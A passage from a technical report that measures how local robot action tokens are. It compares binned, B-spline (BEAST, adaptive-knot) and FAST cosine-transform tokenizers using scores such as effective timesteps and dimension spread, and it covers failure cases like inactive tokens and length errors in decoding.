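Luo and colleagues use one standard deviation as a measure of size in their theory, which suits the bell-shaped patterns they found. An action token's influence may not be bell-shaped. If a token affects only the first and last of four timesteps, and affects them equally, its centre is 2.5, between the two timesteps it doesn't affect. Its standard deviation is 1.5, larger than the 1.12 of a token that affects all four equally. The centre is still useful for a token with one compact effect, because it is the only score here that shows when the effect occurs.

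| Squared changes | Reach (threshold 0.5) | 90% window | Effective timesteps | e^H | Centre | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.12 |

Comparing spread with N can also reveal gaps in a token's influence. Equal changes at n consecutive timesteps have a spread of √((n² − 1)/12), which is 0.5 for two timesteps. If a token has N = 2 but a spread of 1.5, its effects must be far apart.

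### Dimension spread and gain

Adding up the columns of the map instead of the rows gives each action dimension's share r_d of the squared change, and the same formula then gives the dimension spread:

M = 1 / Σ r_d²

The dimension spread M is 1 for a token that moves only the gripper and 7 for one that affects all seven dimensions equally. M depends heavily on the scaling described above, and also on the choice of axes. For example, turning a straight movement along x by 45 degrees in the horizontal plane raises M from 1 to 2.

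Different maps can still have the same N and M. One token might move x during timesteps 1 to 8 and y during timesteps 9 to 16, while another moves x and y equally throughout. Both score N = 16 and M = 2, but applying the formula to all 112 cells at once gives 16 effective cells for the first token and 32 for the second.

None of the scores based on shares says how large the change is, so gain has to accompany them. In the present notation it is

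G = √E / ‖δz‖

where ‖δz‖ is again the size of the token shift. Gain in turn ignores location, and its denominator needs a meaningful distance between tokens. Where the token numbers are arbitrary, as in a learned codebook, √E on its own is the more honest figure, along with a description of the replacement.

### Tokens with almost no effect

Shares become unreliable when the total is close to zero, as a recent test on images shows. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş, 2026) compared two ways to turn an image into a sequence of up to 256 tokens. Patch-derived tokens each start as one small square of the image. Register tokens start as learned vectors with no assigned place and gather information from the whole image. Both tokenizers used the same basic network, quantizer (with 16,384 codebook entries) and training procedure, which randomly cut off the end of the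 token sequence.

For each token position i, Schenkel and colleagues made the same kind of random replacement as Miwa and colleagues, but squared the pixel changes. They then added these values within each output patch j to get s_ij, and computed an entropy over the P patches:

q_ij = s_ij / Σ_j′ s_ij′

H_i = −Σ_j q_ij log q_ij

This is the entropy defined above, computed over patches instead of timesteps. With 256 patches and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when only one patch changes, to about 5.55, when all patches change equally.

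Register tokens were generally more diffuse than patch-derived ones. Entropy mostly fell along the sequence of patch-derived tokens, so their effects went from broad to narrow. Among the register tokens, it stayed comparatively high to the end. Many register tokens still mainly affected one region, although the design had not assigned them to it. Schenkel and colleagues also trained versions with representation alignment (REPA), which pushes the decoder's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision model. This made both kinds of token more diffuse, especially the register tokens.

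With REPA, some register tokens formed a peak at the maximum possible entropy, so the formula alone would rank them as the most global tokens in the study. Schenkel and colleagues attribute the peak to "dead" tokens that contribute almost nothing to the image. Their reconstruction results fit that explanation. With REPA, increasing the number of tokens from 192 to 256 left the register tokenizer's mean absolute pixel error at 0.085 but lowered the patch-derived tokenizer's error from 0.082 to 0.077.

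The same thing could easily happen with actions. If replacing a token changes every command by a millionth, dividing these changes by their total gives sixteen equal shares and N = 16, the same score as a token that controls the whole chunk. If another token changes only one command, by 0.3, it scores 1, and the average of the two scores is 8.5, which describes neither token. A token with exactly no effect has no score, because its shares are zero divided by zero.

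A score must therefore exclude such tokens or give them little weight. The analyst can exclude them by setting a floor, for instance by leaving out any replacement that moves no command beyond its tolerance. The analyst should report the proportion left out next to the score, since it would be a finding in itself if half of a tokenizer's tokens were inactive. For delta actions, the floor should also account for accumulated displacement, or it would exclude the sixteen small errors described earlier.

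Weighting each token by its total squared change needs no floor, but one token can dominate the result. Suppose one of eight tokens affects all sixteen timesteps with a total squared change of 1, and each of the other seven affects a single timestep with a total of 0.01. The weighted average of N is about 15, while the unweighted average is about 2.9. Both are correct, but listing all eight scores is more informative than either average.

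A replacement can leave the motion unchanged even when the token influences it. Yang and colleagues clip shifted tokens to the valid range, so a token already at its highest level keeps its value when the test tries to raise it. The analyst should discard that trial, and count a token as inactive only if a range of replacements that do change its value leaves the motion unchanged.

### Scoring before averaging

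Scoring each chunk's map and then averaging the scores can give a very different result from averaging the maps and then scoring. If a token changes timesteps 1 to 4 in half the chunks and 9 to 12 in the rest, all by the same amount, N is 4 for every chunk but 8 for the averaged map. In the extreme case, a token changes one timestep per chunk, and each of the sixteen is equally likely. Every chunk then scores 1, but the averaged map scores 16, the same as for a token that changes all sixteen timesteps at once. The heat maps of Schenkel and colleagues are averages over many images, so a token that acts on a small area in a different place each time would look diffuse in them.

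Ecologists face the same problem when they pool several communities. In the framework of Reeve and colleagues, the average diversity within communities is never greater than the diversity of the pooled whole, and comparing the two indicates how distinct the communities are. If we treat chunks as communities and timesteps as species, we can divide the pooled score by the average score of the individual chunks to measure how much the timing of the token's effect varies between chunks. The ratio is 2 for the token with two locations and 16 for the one that can appear anywhere. A ratio near 1 means the effect has nearly the same distribution over timesteps in every chunk.

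The inequality depends on the right kind of average. For effective timesteps, it is a harmonic mean weighted by squared change:

N_within = 1 / Σ_j (w_j / N_j)

Here N_j is the score in chunk j, and w_j is that chunk's share of the total squared change over all chunks. A plain mean can break the rule. If a token strongly changes one timestep in one chunk and changes all sixteen imperceptibly in another, the plain mean is 8.5, even though the pooled map scores almost exactly 1. The weighted mean is also about 1, because it gives the imperceptible change almost no weight.

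Averaging the maps over token positions before scoring is even worse. In the running example, each of the 112 binned tokens changes a single cell of its map. With equal steps, the average of the 112 maps has the same value in every cell, so the most local tokenizer possible gets the scores of the most global one, which are 16 effective timesteps and a dimension spread of 7.

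## Binned and spline tokens

A binned token sets a single number, so we can work out its scores without an experiment. For every chunk and every replacement, its effective timesteps and dimension spread are both exactly 1, and its reach is 1 as long as the change exceeds the threshold.

Binning needs 112 tokens for the chunk in the running example, and that number doubles if either the chunk length or the control rate doubles. A spline with eight control points per action dimension needs 56 tokens for the same chunk, but each token affects a stretch of the motion.

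### How a spline limits influence

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. Toussaint (2024) distinguishes knots, waypoints and control points. A knot is a moment in time where one piece ends and the next begins. A waypoint is a point on the path. A control point is a value that pulls the nearby curve towards itself, usually without the curve touching it. The degree is the highest power of time in each piece. Robot policies mostly use degree 3 (cubic), which keeps velocity and acceleration continuous where the pieces meet.

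For one action dimension, the curve is a weighted sum:

y(u) = Σ c_n B_n(u)

Here u is time, scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the chunk, c_n is the nth control point, and B_n is the fixed hump that c_n scales. If c_n changes by δ, the curve changes by δ B_n(u), so it doesn't move where the hump is zero. The influence map of a control point is therefore the square of its hump, and it doesn't depend on the other control points or on the recorded motion.

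A recursion over the degree builds the humps from the knots k_0, k_1, k_2 and so on. At degree 0, each hump is a flat block between two neighbouring knots:

B_n,0(u) = 1 if k_n ≤ u < k_n+1, and 0 otherwise

Each higher degree q blends two neighbouring humps of the degree below:

B_n,q(u) = [(u − k_n) / (k_n+q − k_n)] B_n,q−1(u) + [(k_n+q+1 − u) / (k_n+q+1 − k_n+1)] B_n+1,q−1(u)

A term with a zero denominator counts as zero. The two humps overlap except for one interval at each end, so each blend widens the result by one interval. A block covers one interval between knots, a triangle two, and a cubic hump four. Any moment on a cubic curve therefore depends on only four adjacent control points, as *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models via Time-Discrete and Time-Continuous Velocity Feedforward* (2026) notes of its spline-based VLA.

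*BEAST* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary action chunk as a spline of degree 0 with one control point per timestep. Binning is then the extreme case in which each control point affects only one timestep. Raising the degree makes the motion smoother but spreads each control point's influence over a longer time.

### From a recorded chunk to BEAST tokens

BEAST first scales each action dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1, which keeps a few extreme demonstrations from stretching the scale. It then fits the control points of each dimension separately by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

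c = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀa

The vector a holds the recorded commands. Φ is a table of hump heights with one row per timestep and one column per control point, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula gives the control points directly, so the tokenizer needs no training. Zhou and colleagues report an overhead of 3 to 5 milliseconds per batch.

BEAST next rounds each control point to one of 256 levels and orders the resulting tokens by control point. In the running example, tokens 1 to 7 would hold the first control point of all seven action dimensions, tokens 8 to 14 the second, and so on. The decoder turns the levels back into numbers and multiplies them by Φ. Every chunk has the same number of tokens, so a model can predict them all in one pass instead of one after another.

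Rounding a spline's control points adds more error than fitting the spline. In *ABPolicy*, Yang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared representations of 40-step chunks of real robot motion. Eight unrounded control points per dimension reproduced the commands with a mean error of 0.00031. Rounding them to 256 levels raised the error about eightfold, to 0.0025. Plain binning had an error of 0.0020 but used five times as many tokens.

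### The running example

To show how local these tokens are, this report uses a cubic spline with eight control points per dimension and evenly spaced knots, with the 16 timesteps spread evenly from the start of the curve to its end. The spline is clamped, meaning that it repeats the end knots so that the curve starts at the first control point and ends at the last. The twelve knots are four at 0, one each at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four at 1, which leaves five intervals, each three timesteps long. The table gives this report's calculation of how each control point affects its action dimension.

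| Control point | Timesteps it touches | Number touched | Effective timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2–6 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2–9 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2–12 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5–15 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 8–15 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 11–15 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 14–16 | 3 | 1.2 |

Papers on spline actions call this property "local support", but here a middle control point touches 11 of the 16 timesteps. Four intervals are a small part of a long curve and most of one that has only five. (Zhou and colleagues place timestep t at t/T, so their first timestep falls slightly after the start of the curve. The counts then become 3, 6, 9, 12, 12, 9, 6 and 4.)

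The command barely changes at most of those 11 timesteps, so the effective number is only 4.6. Raising the fourth control point by 0.1 raises the command by 0.067 at timestep 7 but by only 0.0006 at timestep 2. Timesteps 5 to 9 account for 96% of the squared change. With a threshold of 0.01, the reach of this change is 7. Support, reach and effective timesteps are therefore 11, 7 and 4.6 for the same token, so a paper that reports one of them should specify which.

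An engineer tracing a jerk at timestep 8 has to search seven binned tokens, or 28 spline tokens (numbers 15 to 42), which are half the chunk. The spline weights narrow the search, because the fourth and fifth control points in each action dimension supply 94% of the command at that timestep.

With eight control points for sixteen timesteps, no combination of token changes can alter just one timestep. This matters most for the gripper, which typically switches between open and closed. The *BEAST* model card offers an option to use degree 0 for gripper commands. With eight control points, each gripper token would then set only two neighbouring timesteps.

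### Where one chunk meets the next

BEAST uses the clamped ends to avoid a jump between chunks. It sets the first control point of the new chunk equal to the last command of the previous one, subtracts that control point's contribution, and fits the others to what remains. Changing the last control point of one chunk therefore alters that chunk's final three timesteps and, if the robot executes the whole chunk, the start of the next one. An influence map that stops at the chunk's edge misses the effect on the next chunk. The model card lists the constraint as off by default, so an analyst has to check whether it was enabled.

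Yang, Jing and colleagues repair the join after prediction instead. Their policy predicts unrounded control points for 40 timesteps, the first eight of which lie in the past. The software then refits the first few control points to the commands the robot has executed, relying on local support to keep the rest of the plan unchanged. How well that works depends on how many control points it refits. By this report's calculation, the first one affects only the eight past timesteps, but the first four together can alter the curve up to timestep 32, which covers three quarters of the motion still to come.

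### Encoding spreads a change further than decoding

So far the changes have run from control points to commands. In the other direction they spread much further, because the fit chooses all the control points of a dimension together. Suppose someone edits one recorded command in the running example, raising it by 0.1 at timestep 8, and fits the spline again without the ridge penalty. This report's calculation gives the following changes:

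| Control point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −0.002 | 0.027 | −0.050 | 0.061 | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.005 | −0.0005 |

Changing the recording at timestep 8 moves all eight control points. Raising the fourth lifts the curve at timestep 8 but also at timesteps where the recording hasn't changed, so the fit lowers the third to compensate and raises the second to offset that. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, the fourth, third and second tokens shift by about 8, 6 and 3 levels. The other five control points move by less than one level, so their tokens change only if the values were close to a rounding boundary.

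The pattern of token changes does not match the decoder's pattern of influence. The second control point affects only timesteps 2 to 6, but its token changes when the recording changes at timestep 8. The fifth control point supplies 37% of the command at timestep 8, but its token hardly changes. An analyst who perturbed the recording and watched the tokens, as in the reverse test, would therefore misidentify which timesteps each token controls. Encoding and then decoding the edited recording does not reproduce the edit either. The decoded command at timestep 8 rises by only 0.033, and much of the remaining change appears at neighbouring timesteps.

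### Degree and number of control points

The number of control points, N, and the degree, P, determine how local a spline token is. With evenly spaced knots, there are N − P intervals, and a middle control point affects P + 1 of them (or all of them, if there are fewer). Raising the degree therefore makes each middle control point affect a larger share of the motion, until it affects every interval. The BEAST software uses degree 4 by default. In the running example, that would extend the reach of the two middle control points from 11 timesteps to 14, which is every timestep except the first and last.

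Adding control points works the other way. The figures below are again this report's calculations, for a cubic spline over 16 timesteps.

| Control points per dimension | Tokens per chunk | Timesteps a middle one touches | Its effective timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 14 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 56 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 84 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 112 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Binning | 112 | 1 | 1 |

A spline with 16 control points has as many tokens as binning but is still less local. In a longer chunk, each control point affects a smaller fraction of the timesteps. For a real toy kitchen, Zhou and colleagues gave one of their models 15 control points for 80 timesteps at 35 commands per second. If that spline was cubic, a middle control point affected 26 or 27 timesteps, a third of the chunk. That is about 0.75 seconds, nearly the same as 11 timesteps at 15 commands per second. Comparisons between chunks of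 different lengths therefore need the reach in seconds as well as the fraction.

The ablation by Zhou and colleagues gives little sign that shorter reach makes for a better policy. They varied the number of control points for 20-step chunks on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five instructions in a row. Adding control points makes each token more local. The robot completed 3.88 instructions on average with five control points and 4.43 with ten, but 4.20, 4.32 and 4.23 with 15, 20 and 25. More control points also mean more tokens to predict, which may offset any benefit from shorter reach.

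Binning did far worse in the same model, completing 1.41 instructions. Compression can't fully explain the gap, because a spline version with 20 control points for 20 timesteps compresses nothing and still reached 4.32. The two versions also predicted differently. The binned version predicted one timestep at a time, token by token, while the spline version predicted a whole chunk in a single pass. With identical BEAST tokens, switching from one-at-a-time to single-pass prediction raised the CALVIN score from 71% to 88%. A difference of that size between two tokenizers is therefore not evidence about locality unless the policies generate their tokens in the same way.

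A spline control point has local support, meaning it affects only a limited stretch of the motion, but a token has the same limited reach only if it encodes a single control point. *LAST* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits spline control points by ridge regression and then quantizes them with learned codebooks, first coarsely and then with a correction. Such a token affects every part of the motion governed by the control points its codebook entry changes, which could well be the entire chunk.

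### Knots that follow the motion

With evenly spaced knots, a control point affects the same length of time in a careful insertion as in a sweep through empty space. *B-spline Policy* (Han, Xiong et al., 2026) instead places the knots according to the demonstration. It fits a spline with very few knots, measures the error, inserts a knot using a criterion that favours the worst-fitting region, and repeats until the largest error falls below a tolerance. Smooth stretches get few knots and contact gets many. A control point near a grasp may therefore affect a handful of timesteps and one in free motion several times as many, so an average over the whole task would describe neither. *SplineWAM* (Guo, Han et al., 2026), a policy that predicts future video along with the actions, adopts the same approach to placing knots.

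The tolerance sets the trade-off, but the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. On LIBERO, SplineWAM succeeded in 98.0% of trials at a tolerance of 0.005 (on the −1 to 1 scale), 90.8% at 0.025 and 74.7% at 0.05. Han and colleagues found almost no effect on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The score was 0.65 at tolerances of both 1 and 8, although the looser fit used well under half as many control points. Push-T commands run from roughly 0 to 512, so a tolerance of 8 corresponds to about 0.03 on the −1 to 1 scale. On LIBERO, the success rate had already fallen by about 7 points at 0.025. Pushing a block is probably more forgiving of error than grasping.

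Guo and colleagues also tested the BEAST representation in their own model. With it, the model scored 66.6% on LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of LIBERO, and 65.0% on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa, compared with 66.3% and 69.1% for ordinary action chunks. A version with adaptive knots, trained without SplineWAM's realignment of the video, scored 70.7% and 69.5%. These are single runs, and the adaptive version also varies how long the robot acts before the next prediction, so reach may explain little of the gain.

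### When the policy predicts the knots

With adaptive knots, the policy has to output the knot times as well as the control points. B-spline Policy and SplineWAM output both as continuous numbers. *BEST* (Luka-He, 2026), a small extension of BEAST, turns both into tokens. On a seven-dimensional robot, this adds one knot-time token for every seven control-point tokens. BEST also always places a knot when the gripper opens or closes.

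Han and colleagues list "local error isolation" among the advantages of B-splines, because an error in one control point doesn't distort the whole prediction. An error in a knot can affect more of the curve. Each cubic hump depends on five knots, and moving one knot reshapes every hump that uses it, so the curve can change over as many as six intervals, compared with four for a control point. In SplineWAM all action dimensions share their knots, so the change also appears in every dimension. If the running example used shared knots, moving the one at 0.4 could alter 14 timesteps in all seven dimensions, or 98 of the 112 commands, compared with 11 commands for a control point.

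The effect of moving a knot depends on the motion. Guo and colleagues describe the effect as retiming the curve instead of shifting it. If all the control points of a dimension are equal, its curve is flat and moving a knot doesn't change it. Mapping a knot's influence therefore takes many chunks, whereas one chunk is enough for a control point.

SplineWAM predicts each knot time as an absolute position, so a wrong value moves only that knot. If the policy predicted the gaps between knots instead, lengthening the first gap by one timestep would delay every later knot by one timestep. Guo and colleagues tried both and found that absolute times worked better. They list the accumulation of errors along the window as a drawback of predicting gaps.

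Changing one knot's time can move other knots even when the times are absolute. A policy can predict knots out of order, so SplineWAM's decoder raises any knot that comes before its predecessor to the predecessor's time. Suppose the knots fall at timesteps 3, 6, 9 and 12, and a replacement moves the first to 10. The decoder then moves the next two to 10 as well, so one changed value shifts three knots. A small change to the first knot would not move the others, so the measured reach depends more on the size of the test change for a knot than for a control point.

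Some changes also alter how long the chunk lasts, because in SplineWAM the predicted knot times determine the number of decoded commands. If the clean chunk has 30 commands and the altered one has 34, the last four have no counterparts in the clean chunk. The simplest remedy is to compare only the commands both versions contain and report the change in length separately. SplineWAM also predicts 36 pairs of knot and control point, but the last four control points have no effect on the motion, so the analyst should exclude them before averaging.

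Guo and colleagues compute something close to an influence map while the robot is running. The robot keeps moving during each prediction, so the start of the new motion has to agree with commands already under way. To correct the prediction, they calculate the Jacobian, a table of how much changing each knot and control point would move the decoded commands, and use it to choose the adjustment. A standard correction method instead adjusts the predicted values directly, as if each row of the spline's parameters controlled one timestep. With the same trained model, using the Jacobian raised success from 39.4% to 47.5% on LIBERO-Plus and from 63.8% to 65.7% on RoboCasa. On three tasks with physical robots, at 30 trials each, success rose from 10% to 23%, from 13% to 27% and from 47% to 60%.

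## Cosine-transform tokens and byte-pair encoding

FAST, the tokenizer of Pertsch and colleagues, builds each action dimension from cosine waves that run from the first timestep to the last, then packs several wave coefficients into each token. The waves spread a token's influence over the whole chunk, whereas a spline control point moves only the stretch of curve where its basis function is nonzero. The packing spreads a token's influence over several action dimensions and sometimes disturbs the coefficients of every later token.

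### From commands to tokens

For the running example of 16 timesteps and 7 action dimensions, FAST works as follows.

1. Normalize each action dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. Apply the DCT to each dimension separately, which gives one coefficient for a constant level and 15 for waves of rising frequency.
3. Multiply every coefficient by 10 and round it to the nearest integer. A larger multiplier keeps more detail but leaves fewer zeros.
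4. Flatten the table into one list of 112 integers, with the constant coefficients of all seven dimensions first, then their slowest waves, and so on up to the fastest.
5. Compress the list with BPE, which starts from single integers and keeps giving the most frequent neighbouring pair a token of its own until the vocabulary has 1,024 entries.

The decoder expands the tokens into integers, arranges them in a 16-by-7 table, divides by 10, inverts the DCT and undoes the normalization. Every step is reversible except the rounding in step 3.

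Low frequencies carry the overall shape of a movement and high frequencies its sharp jumps. By this report's calculation, a command that rises steadily from −1 to 1 over the chunk becomes 0, −24, 0, −3, 0, −1 and ten zeros. A gripper command that jumps from −1 to 1 halfway through needs eight non-zero integers. (These figures, and those below, assume the usual orthonormal form of the DCT.)

BPE is the only part of FAST that is learned from data. Training it takes a few minutes per dataset. Pertsch and colleagues also offer FAST+, a universal version trained on about a million one-second chunks from many robots. An influence map for FAST applies to only one trained vocabulary, since the same token number can stand for a different run of integers in another.

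### One coefficient changes every timestep

The decoder computes the command at timestep t of one action dimension as

x_t = ¼ c_0 + √(1/8) Σ c_k cos θ_t, with θ_t = π(2t − 1)k / 32

where c_0 is the constant coefficient and the sum runs over waves k = 1 to 15. Wave k goes through k half-cycles in the course of the chunk. If c_k changes by δ, every command changes by δ times the height of that wave. With 16 timesteps none of these waves is exactly zero at any timestep, so a change to one coefficient alters all 16 commands in its dimension and none in the other six.

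The shares p_t = cos²θ_t / 8 add up to 1, and their squares add up to Σ cos⁴θ_t / 64. Since cos⁴θ = 3/8 + ½ cos 2θ + ⅛ cos 4θ, and the two cosine terms normally sum to zero over the chunk, Σ cos⁴θ_t is 16 × 3/8 = 6. The effective number of timesteps is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares, 64/6 or about 10.7, which is two thirds of 16. The constant coefficient scores 16 because it changes every command equally. Wave 8 also scores 16 because its cosine has the same size at every timestep and only the sign varies.

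The next table gives this report's calculation for a change of one level, or 0.1 in the coefficient.

| Coefficient | Change in each command | Reach at a threshold of 0.01 | Effective timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.025 | 16 | 16 |
| Wave 8 | 0.025 | 16 | 16 |
| Waves 4 and 12 | 0.014 to 0.033 | 16 | 10.7 |
| Waves 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 0.007 to 0.035 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Odd waves | 0.003 to 0.035 | 14 | 10.7 |

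An effect that scores 10.7 can span more than eleven timesteps. Wave 1 is strongest at the two ends of the chunk and weakest in the middle, so its 90% window is all sixteen timesteps. In a 15-step chunk, the usual score is 10, and every odd wave is exactly zero at timestep 8. Whatever the chunk length, the influence runs the length of the chunk, so doubling the chunk's duration doubles the reach in seconds. With a spline, adding control points can prevent this increase.

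Although the code lacks locality, each coefficient contributes a known amount to each command, and the contributions add up. In the steady rise above, waves 1, 3 and 5 contribute −0.083, 0.031 and −0.017 to the command at timestep 8, for a total of −0.069, compared with a true value of −0.067. An engineer tracing a jerk at timestep 8 therefore has to consider every coefficient, but can rank their contributions by size without running an experiment.

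With delta actions, every wave except the constant one sums to zero over the chunk. Changing the coefficient of one of these waves bends the path but leaves the total commanded displacement the same, provided the robot executes all sixteen commands. Raising the constant coefficient by one level adds 0.4 to the total on the normalized scale. Rounding errors in the constant coefficient therefore carry over from one fully executed chunk to the next, while errors in the other coefficients make the path stray within a chunk. Dong and colleagues measured such straying over 20-step chunks and found that FAST's tracking error exceeded 5 millimetres in 48.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% to 91.9% for three learned tokenizers and none for their own.

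The encoder spreads changes just as widely. Raising a single command by 0.1 changes all sixteen coefficients of its dimension, but none by more than 0.35 of a level. If the other commands are zero, rounding removes this change, and a one-timestep spike has to exceed about 0.14 to change any token.

Pertsch and colleagues accept all this because DCT tokens give a policy a more informative target to predict. They trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four random points, and sampled the curve at anywhere from 25 to 800 timesteps. With binned tokens, the error rose steeply as the sampling became finer, until the model just copied the first value, whereas with DCT tokens the error stayed low at every sampling rate. The curves themselves were equally complex at every rate, so the difference came from the tokens.

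### One token stands for several coefficients

Before BPE, FAST has as many integers as binning has tokens. The compression ratio is therefore also the average number of coefficients per token. Pertsch and colleagues report these counts for one-second chunks:

| Dataset | Action dimensions | Commands per second | Binned tokens | FAST tokens | Coefficients per FAST token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
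| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 | 1.75 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 | 3.6 |
| Table bussing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 | 5.0 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 | 13.2 |

Individual tokens probably vary widely around the averages, because a long run of zeros near the end of the list can fit into one token, while a large and unusual value near the start may need its own.

Neighbouring integers in the list belong to different action dimensions, and in the running example no dimension repeats within any seven consecutive coefficients. A token that stands for four consecutive coefficients can therefore change 64 of the 112 commands, compared with one for a binned token and 11 for a middle spline control point. If all four coefficients change by the same amount, the dimension spread is 4.

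The number of effective timesteps usually stays between 10.7 and 16. For example, a token that changes the constant coefficient of the gripper and wave 1 of the first dimension equally has 14.2. A token that covers eight or more consecutive coefficients can include two from the same dimension, and their waves may partly cancel. Equal changes to the constant coefficient and wave 1 of one dimension reinforce each other at one end of the chunk and oppose each other at the other, which lowers the number to 7.5. A longer token can therefore be more local in time than a shorter one.

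The order of the columns in the dataset also affects which dimensions share a token, because BPE merges only neighbours. Dong and colleagues point out that vertical movement and rotation about the vertical axis may occur together, but no fixed order can put all related coordinates side by side. Their alternative, Set-BPE, ignores the order. On their own motion symbols (not DCT coefficients), it needed 6.6% to 10.7% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE on new data, and success on LIBERO was 96.9%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary BPE.

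One could also flatten the table one dimension at a time. A run of four coefficients would then usually change 16 commands in one dimension instead of 64 in four. Pertsch and colleagues put the low frequencies first because it made the robot's behaviour more stable. *TOAST*, which uses a different method of merging, found almost no difference on LIBERO with all the training data (91.4% for one dimension at a time and 91.3% for low frequencies first). With a sixteenth of the data, one dimension at a time scored 42.8% and low frequencies first scored 36.0%. The evidence doesn't settle which order is better for a policy, but flattening one dimension at a time makes the tokens easier to read.

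Without BPE, each coefficient gets its own token, as in the DCT version that Yang and colleagues compared with PCA. Pertsch and colleagues tried leaving out BPE on table bussing and shirt folding. The policies did worse than with BPE but better than with binning. These policies had to predict hundreds of tokens per chunk, many of them zeros.

### When the replacement has a different length

Replacing a FAST token can also change how many integers the list contains. For example, a chunk with four timesteps and two action dimensions, x and y, has eight integers. Below, x0 is the constant coefficient of x, x1 is the coefficient of its first wave, and so on. In this example, the chunk's four tokens stand for (6, −4), (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, 0), and an analyst replaces the second one.

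| Second token | x0 | y0 | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 | x3 | y3 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the original | 6 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| (5, 0) | 6 | −4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| (3) | 6 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | none | |
| (3, 0, 0) | 6 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The replacement (5, 0) has the same length as the original, so only x1 changes, rising by two levels, and y moves as before. The replacement (3) drops only a zero, but every later integer shifts one place earlier. The −1 that belonged to x now sets a wave of y, and the 2 that belonged to y now sets a wave of x. If the decoder fills the empty last place with a zero, the total change in the commands is 0.37, compared with 0.20 for (5, 0).

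The effect of a length error also depends on the token's position. An error near the start of the list moves the large low-frequency coefficients into the wrong places, while one among the closing zeros may change nothing. For example, replacing the final (0, 0) with a single 0 and filling the gap with another 0 gives back the original motion.

The decoder needs exactly 112 integers to fill a table of 16 by 7. Dong and colleagues report that when the count is wrong, the official FAST release aborts decoding and the policy outputs a stationary rest action for the whole chunk, so one missing integer cancels about a second of motion. Their "soft decoding" adds zeros to a short list and cuts the end off a long one. This improved FAST's success rates in their experiments, and they used it for all their FAST results. They reason that the coefficients shrink towards zero at the high-frequency end,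 so padding or trimming there changes little.

Liu and colleagues argue that padding and truncation are dangerous because a length error can shift one joint's coefficients into the next joint's place and cause unpredictable motion. They prefer the robot to stop. The small example supports them when the error comes early. The argument for soft decoding applies only to the end of the list, not to the coefficients that shift between the wrong token and the end. Soft decoding's better success rates may mean that most length errors come late, or that a distorted chunk usually harms the task less than a pause, but neither would show that it is safe for people near the robot.

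It is unclear how often policies make such errors. With FAST, the policies of Liu and colleagues succeeded in 23.0% of trials on LIBERO, 24.0% on RoboMimic, 7.1% on MetaWorld and 13.2% on RoboCasa, below binning on all but LIBERO. Liu and colleagues attribute the low success rates to sequences that do not decode. But *TOAST* reports that such sequences were rare, and its policy with a rebuilt FAST vocabulary reached 92.4% on LIBERO. Dong and colleagues reached 92.8% with soft decoding. Both used large pretrained models. Liu and colleagues used a four-layer transformer, and their LIBERO trials covered only the hardest part, which has long tasks, so decoding failures probably explain only some of the gap. A large model may also be better at producing the right number of integers.

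Checking the total length does not catch every shift. If a policy generates (3) instead of (3, 0) and later (0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0), the list still has eight integers and decodes without an error, but the coefficients in between are in the wrong places. ActionCodec2, the tokenizer of Dong and colleagues, avoids malformed sequences by letting the policy choose only tokens that fit the remaining places. None of its sequences failed to decode in 12,510 test episodes. A similar rule for FAST could guarantee the right total, but it would not stop a policy from choosing a token that is too short and then one that is too long by the same amount.

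### Counting failures in the score

A locality score needs an explicit rule for these failures, because each way of handling them distorts it differently. If a rest action replaces the chunk, the influence map is the difference between the original motion and standing still, whichever token caused the failure. The failure would score 16 effective timesteps during a steady movement. It would score 1 in a chunk where the arm moves at only one timestep, as if the token were perfectly local, and it would seem to have no effect in a stationary chunk. The *TOAST* pipeline discards a sequence that doesn't decode and runs the policy again on the next observation while the robot continues with its current chunk, so there is no altered chunk to compare.

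This report suggests calculating the effective timesteps and dimension spread only from replacements of the same length, and reporting alongside them the share of replacements that changed the length. For replacements that changed the length, the analyst should state what the decoder does and how large the resulting change is. Leaving them out without saying so would make FAST look better than it is, since random replacements from a vocabulary of mixed lengths will often fail. If 60 of 100 replacements have the wrong length, the score is based on only the other 40.

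The analyst should also group the maps by coefficient instead of by token position. The fifth token of one chunk may start at the 6th coefficient and the fifth token of another at the 15th, depending on the lengths of the four tokens before it. Averaging all the fifth tokens would mix slow waves with fast ones, and the hand's position with the gripper. For the same reason, a token copied from the same position in another chunk may not cover the same coefficients.

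### What the first few tokens carry

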